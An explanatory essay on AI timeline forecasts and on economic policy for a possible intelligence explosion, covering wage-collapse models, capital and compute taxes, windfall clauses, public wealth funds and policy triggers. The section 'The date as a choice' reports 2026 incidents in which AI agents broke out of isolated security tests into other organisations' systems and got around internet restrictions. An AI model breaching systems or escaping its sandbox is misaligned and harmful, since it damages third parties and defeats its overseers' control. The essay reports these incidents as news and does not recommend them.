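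Recent panels have instead underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result it achieved at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute's newer panel expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a test of very hard programming problems. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Later scores could be lower because the test's problems change, but this is a large error for such a short-range forecast.

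Forecasts from a survey about AI progress in 2025 were much more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional. Half of the participants expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030. Their success is a reason to take people with short timelines seriously, but predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting superintelligence.

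The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of its members would later say that a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030 best matched what had happened. The panel's answer was 23%, which many readers mistook for the probability of the scenario itself. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

Panels that were surprised by AI's test scores should probably expect AGI sooner than they do. But earlier predictions of superintelligence failed even when computers improved as expected, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions that it will arrive within a few years.

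### Combining the parts

An estimate for 2036 needs a probability that companies fully automate AI research in time, and a probability that superintelligence then follows quickly enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2032. If that happens, suppose there is a 60% chance of superintelligence within four years:

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

This gives a 30% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2036 through that path. Both inputs are assumptions. The first implies much slower progress than Kokotajlo's median of 2028, but faster progress than most surveys would suggest. The second is close to Lifland's December 2025 estimate of a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of an automated coder.

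| Assumed chance of full automation by 2032 | 30% chance of superintelligence within four years | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| 75% | 23% | 45% | 68% |

Someone who doubts both steps gets 8%, and someone confident of both gets 68%. Neither has to hold an extreme view about either step.

The second probability has to be estimated only for cases in which automation comes by 2032, because these may differ from the rest. Eth and Davidson, for example, consider an explosion more likely if automation comes early. Kokotajlo is unsure, because a later takeoff could use the much larger computing capacity companies would have built by then.

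The calculation also leaves out some ways superintelligence could arrive by the end of 2036. AI research might be fully automated in 2029 and lead to superintelligence six years later, or it might be automated after 2032 and be followed by a fast takeoff. If there were another 15% chance of full automation between 2033 and 2035, and a one-in-three chance that it then led to superintelligence in time, the total would rise from 30% to 35%.

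### The date as a choice

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can slow down, at least briefly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be an isolated security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in its own tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

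In September, after another OpenAI agent had got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training and use of tools by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. Development continued, and by November OpenAI's staff were describing their work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Amodei called for a more lasting change in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Evaluators can reveal dangers, but they slow development only if someone acts on their findings. President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

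The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* to recommend, not predict, that governments delay superintelligence by about a decade. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow development and check each other's compliance. Had they not intervened, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios (*First look*) that with the slowdown, development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

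Kokotajlo explains the plan in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Countries would limit the pace of AI research, make companies publish how they train their models, and let others catch up with the leaders. AI would reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and stay there while researchers worked on alignment. About 99% of the computing suitable for AI sits in large data centres, which governments could declare and inspect. The equipment for checking would add only an estimated 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

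They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. If the 30% estimate assumes no deal, and a deal would certainly prevent superintelligence before 2037, the overall chance falls to between 24% and 28.5%. Because a deal is unlikely, the possibility of one lowers the forecast only slightly, even though an actual deal would have a large effect.

A failed deal could also make the takeoff faster. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, they could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Under the plan, governments would prevent this by destroying the data centres built since the agreement, but they would have to do so just as they stopped trusting each other, when each would have the most reason to keep its own.

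## What the timing means for sharing gains and losses

If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right and companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, governments have about two years to decide how people will share the gains and losses. If AGI arrives around 2050, the median date of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, they have more than twenty. Some measures fit into either period, but others have usually taken longer than two years:

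| Measure | How long it took |
|---|---|
| American tax cuts of 2017 | Seven weeks from the bill to the president's signature |
| American pandemic payments to households, 2020 | Less than three weeks from the law to the first payments |
| Minimum tax of 15% on large companies | Over two years from the agreement between more than 130 countries (2021) to its first use (2024) |
| Alaska's oil fund | More than five years from the vote that created it (1976) to the first payment to residents (1982) |
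| Norway's oil fund | Six years from the law (1990) to the first deposit (1996) |
| United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea | Nine years of negotiation (1973–1982) and twelve more before it took effect |

Some of the slow cases could have gone faster (Norway, for example, waited until it had a budget surplus to deposit), but the pattern is clear enough to plan with. A rich country can start paying people within weeks of their losing their jobs, while work on a treaty or a fund that builds up gradually has to begin years ahead.

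### What can wait for better AI

Governments might leave the whole problem to superintelligence, which should be better than they are at designing taxes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, extra money spent on searching for drugs without AI helps only until then.

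The reasoning fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and the superintelligence that came later would belong to that group. The reasoning also fails when a solution depends on how fast people can act. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily make this much faster.

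Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them.

Countries have a selfish reason to agree to share before anyone has won, because extra wealth matters less the more a country already has. Suppose four times the wealth is only twice as valuable to a country. A guaranteed fifth of the total is then worth about 45% as much as the whole, while a one-in-five chance of the whole is worth 20%. Once one side has won, sharing would leave it with a fifth or four-fifths instead of everything, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share.

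The same fact makes the promise hard to believe. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to build superintelligence might automate over 99% of the economy and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very difficult and hope AI will help. An early agreement is therefore most valuable if it also gives the other parties something concrete, such as shares, inspectors or data centres on their own territory.

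### When the leader pulls away

The speed of takeoff determines how much a small lead matters. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Suppose a leader starts to advance at ten times today's pace while a follower four months behind continues at today's pace. After four months, the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up, but the leader is now ahead by 40 months of progress at today's pace.

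| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap if the follower never speeds up | Gap if the follower speeds up four months later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months of today's progress | 4 months |
| 4 | 40 months | 40 months |
| 8 | 76 months | 40 months |
| 12 | 112 months | 40 months |

In the right-hand column, the follower is always four months behind the leader, but that gap equals more than three years of progress at today's pace.

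The gap would be smaller if the leader couldn't keep its advantage to itself. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another. A rival could steal the leader's finished model and catch up almost at once, though it would still need enough chips to run the model. Both companies may buy chips and training data from the same suppliers, and if the leader sells access to its best model, the follower can use that model in its own research. Chan and colleagues mention this kind of diffusion as one thing that could preserve checks on power. They also note that companies use new systems internally first, so a leader worried about rivals could delay its releases.

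If competitors keep up, they will push prices down and customers will get much of the benefit. If they don't, one company will keep the profits, and only its home country will be able to tax them easily. A plan for a fast takeoff therefore has to deal with power as well as income, and most of it has to be ready before the takeoff begins.

### Jobs and wages in a slower takeoff

A slow takeoff gives governments time to try different policies. One state could pay for retraining, another could insure workers against a fall in wages, and other states could copy whichever worked.

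*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, compares three scenarios for the United States in 2030 without giving probabilities for them. GDP is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. When the researchers asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, the median answers came close to the substantial scenario.

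In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. National income is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it falls from 60% to 45%. If that share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a group earn about 1% less than they would have without AI (1.32 × 45 = 59.4), while capital owners earn about 80% more.

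In the model, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in all other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. Helping an office worker become an electrician would then be a very good investment, but a poor one if robots could soon do the same work. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between AI and research, so it describes an economy before a takeoff better than one during it.

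Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so a government can't tell from steady employment figures today which one it is in.

### How automation could make wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look further ahead, to AI that can do every task people can. In their model, work consists of many small tasks that need different amounts of computing. Machines can do all tasks below a certain complexity, and people are needed for the rest. This limit rises over time.

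Automation pulls wages in two directions. It makes the economy more productive, which raises them, but it also pushes workers into fewer and fewer tasks. Investment helps workers, because machines are more useful when people do the remaining tasks alongside them. Wages collapse if automation gets too far ahead of investment. In the model this happens when:

share of tasks machines can do ÷ share only people can do = capital ÷ labour

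The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and machines that can do 61% of tasks. At that ratio of capital to labour, wages collapse once machines can do 82% of tasks, because the ratio of automated to remaining tasks (82 to 18) is then also about 4.6. If the capital stock doubles first, the threshold rises to 90%. Workers could therefore lose most of their bargaining power while full automation is still far off.

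| Scenario | Automation | What happens to wages | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output | About 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete | 18% a year after the collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years | 18% a year after the collapse |
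| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then slow progress on a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse early and begin to recover around year 9 | Continues as capital accumulates |

After a collapse, another worker adds no more to output than another unit of capital. The paper's starting values imply that wages fall by about 64%, while the yearly return on capital, after subtracting wear and tear, rises from about 6% to 40%. Labour's share of income would drop from 66% to 18% with the original stock of capital, and would keep falling every year as capital grew.

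How a person fares depends on how much capital they own. By the same arithmetic, a worker who owns a little under 60% of the average amount would break even, because the higher return would make up for the lost wages. A worker with no savings would lose almost two-thirds of their income even as the economy boomed.

The bout of automation is the most awkward scenario for policymakers. Its early years look much like those of the aggressive AGI scenario, but workers need help for several years, not permanently as they would under AGI. A government facing a sudden fall in wages may not know which of the two has begun. It could start with payments that shrink if wages recover, which would suit both scenarios.

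These results are illustrations, and small additions to the assumptions change them. If minerals or some other input in fixed supply receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Wages can keep growing despite AGI if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Slowing automation also helps workers, but it reduces output by a growing share. Korinek concludes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that economic policy has to be adaptive because the scenarios differ.

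### Inequality when capital does the work

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that before full automation, the rich could not keep increasing their share of wealth indefinitely just by saving. More machines made workers more valuable and each machine less so, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit, they say, and nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to whichever of their heirs saved most.

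The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If income came only from capital, its Gini coefficient might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

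Owning a house would help less than many families expect, because a cheap house doesn't help make robots or computers. Private companies, which few people can invest in, have increased their share of American corporate capital from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment for their underused workers to use.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, singles out that claim and the claim that labour's share will fall to zero. He complains that the argument is hard to keep track of because it combines how well machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says that economic arguments about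 AI often depend on unstated assumptions.

Both claims Albrecht picks out do need strong assumptions. Labour's share goes to zero only if machines can do everything that matters. Trammell and Patel grant that labour's share could even rise if people remain necessary for some important goods. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can grow forever if enough hard tasks remain.

Trammell and Patel also list remedies other than a tax on capital. Governments could make it easier for small savers to invest in fast-growing companies, encourage those companies to sell shares to the public, or require the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would in a simple model provide an income without discouraging saving. This tax would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated. Their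 case for taxing capital is therefore stronger for readers who worry about the power of the very rich than for those who mainly want nobody to be poor.

### Enhanced people and copied brains

Gains from AI go first to whoever owns the chips, the models and the companies. Gains from human enhancement would spread differently, because parents would buy it for one child at a time and the children might pass on any genetic advantage. Those children would earn more about 25 years later, and governments could tax the extra pay through an ordinary income tax. Governments could also widen access by paying for the treatment, as some already do for IVF.

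Nobody could copy a genetically enhanced scientist a million times, so a single company could not collect most of the gains. But families that missed the first generation of enhancement might stay behind for a long time, and a government can't redistribute genes as it can company shares.

If full automation came first, much of this advantage would disappear. Trammell and Patel expect inherited knowledge, culture and genes to matter less and less for income, and inherited wealth to determine nearly all of it. A family that paid for a cleverer child might then have done better to buy shares.

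Brain emulations would be more like AI, since their owners could copy them as software. Who gained would depend on whether the law let emulated people own property and keep their wages. MacAskill and Moorhouse list both among the economic rights governments may have to consider for digital minds, and they want work on such questions to begin before an intelligence explosion.

### Promises, funds and taxes

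In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away a large share of any profits that are enormous compared with the world economy. For example, a company might promise 20% of its profits above 1% of world output. World output is somewhat over $110 trillion a year, so the company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $1.1 trillion. If it made $3 trillion in a year, it would owe about $380 billion, or about $46 for every person alive.

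Companies have to sign before takeoff, while the very large profits they promise to share still seem unlikely and the promise has a low expected cost. The promise's main weakness is enforcement, because a company might be more powerful than the courts when payment is due. A company in the middle of a takeoff might also spend all its income on chips and report no profit.

A public wealth fund owns assets on behalf of citizens and can pay them an income. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman suggested that large American companies give such a fund shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. The fund would own about 5% of each company after two years and 22% after ten, so starting early makes a large difference unless the government is willing to take a big stake at once. A 2025 US law already applies a similar idea on a very small scale, putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child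 born from 2025 to 2028.

Funds also create a conflict of interest. If every citizen's income depends on the profits of a few AI companies, voters may not want the government to slow those companies down, even for good reasons.

A national tax on capital can wait longer, because a parliament can pass one in months. But *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel 2024) explains why its timing is difficult. Before people decide how much to save, standard theory recommends no tax on capital, since a tax would discourage saving. Once they have saved, a tax can no longer change that decision, so the best rate is different. Governments are always somewhere between these two points. If investors expect a heavy tax after takeoff, they may invest less now or move elsewhere.

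High returns let investors shift capital between countries faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes more than eight years before the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At the 40% return in Korinek and Suh's model, it takes a little over a year. Countries would have to agree on a common tax before takeoff, because afterwards capital could move faster than they could negotiate.

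A tax on compute is easier to collect, since large data centres are hard to hide. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns at first, then the same as other capital once there is enough of it, so the tax would suit the transition better than the long run. Governments wouldn't have to introduce it before takeoff, but they would need to know in advance where the chips are and who uses them. Taxing land and minerals would not drive them abroad, but income from natural resources is only about 5% of world income today, which limits how much the tax could raise.

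### Buying a share in advance

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Governments would still regulate the companies, but would promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes. Rivals such as China could own part of an American company, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, which would give them less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

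Bostrom compares this plan, which is meant to spread ownership through shares, with an AGI project owned by the American government. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in that project, 95.8% of the world's people would have none, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. World share ownership is only slightly less unequal, with an estimated coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, and billions of people are too poor to buy any shares. Bostrom answers that governments and charities could buy shares for them, and that taxes on profits would spread the gains further.

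The plan's best feature is that it can start immediately. New international bodies may take years or decades to set up, but many AI companies and their suppliers already sell shares. People would have to buy before takeoff, because once everyone expects the profits, share prices will include them. Bostrom describes the plan as "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

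His promise not to impose punitive taxes could conflict with the other instruments. A government that makes it in 2027 may find in 2032 that it needs such a tax to support people whose wages have collapsed. It could avoid this by publishing the tax rates for very large profits now, so that investors know them before they invest.

### Rules that wait for evidence

Acting early also has risks. In the 1970s, many governments expected companies to start mining metals from the deep seabed soon. They wrote detailed rules for sharing the proceeds into the Law of the Sea convention, but the United States and other industrial countries objected. Negotiators had to rewrite the mining rules in 1994 before most of those countries would join. By 2025, nobody had begun commercial mining in international waters.

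A heavy tax on compute could fail if takeoff is decades away. It would slow useful investment for years and push data centres abroad, and voters might reject a better version later. A treaty based on today's leading companies could also protect them from competitors.

Provisional rules reduce this risk. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, and designed to avoid locking in major decisions. Intelsat's members began under interim agreements in 1964, and the permanent ones took effect only in 1973.

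Governments can also pass laws now that take effect only when a measurement crosses a threshold. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. These measures include emergency plans for severe disruption to the labour market. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a marker for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers.

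Different measures need different triggers:

| Trigger | What it could start | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI does half of machine-learning research | Outside inspection, and any agreement to share power or slow down | Companies measure it themselves |
| One company's profits pass 1% of world output | Windfall payments | Profits may come late, or the company may hide them |
| Labour's share of income falls by five points | Higher taxes on capital and payments to households | The figures arrive late, and statisticians revise them |

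The research trigger could take effect soon. Anthropic's own index of the work its model leads was at 26% in August 2026, though that index doesn't measure quite the same thing. Crossing the threshold wouldn't prove that a takeoff had begun, so it should lead only to measures that governments can easily reverse, such as inspections.

The income trigger works well in a slow takeoff but badly in a fast one, because official statistics lag behind events. If AI advances at ten times today's pace, a statistic that is three months old misses as much progress as 30 months would bring today. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* reports that Trammell has also discussed how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. Such a measure might show, before wages fall, that machines no longer need workers.

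A trigger also has to withstand opposition from the people who would lose money because of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect those who stand to gain great power from AI to fight harder to keep it once they know who they are. They would have a chance to block a law that needs a new vote after the threshold is reached. If the law instead starts automatically and expires after two years unless parliament renews it, they would have to wait until the first payments have gone out before trying to block it.
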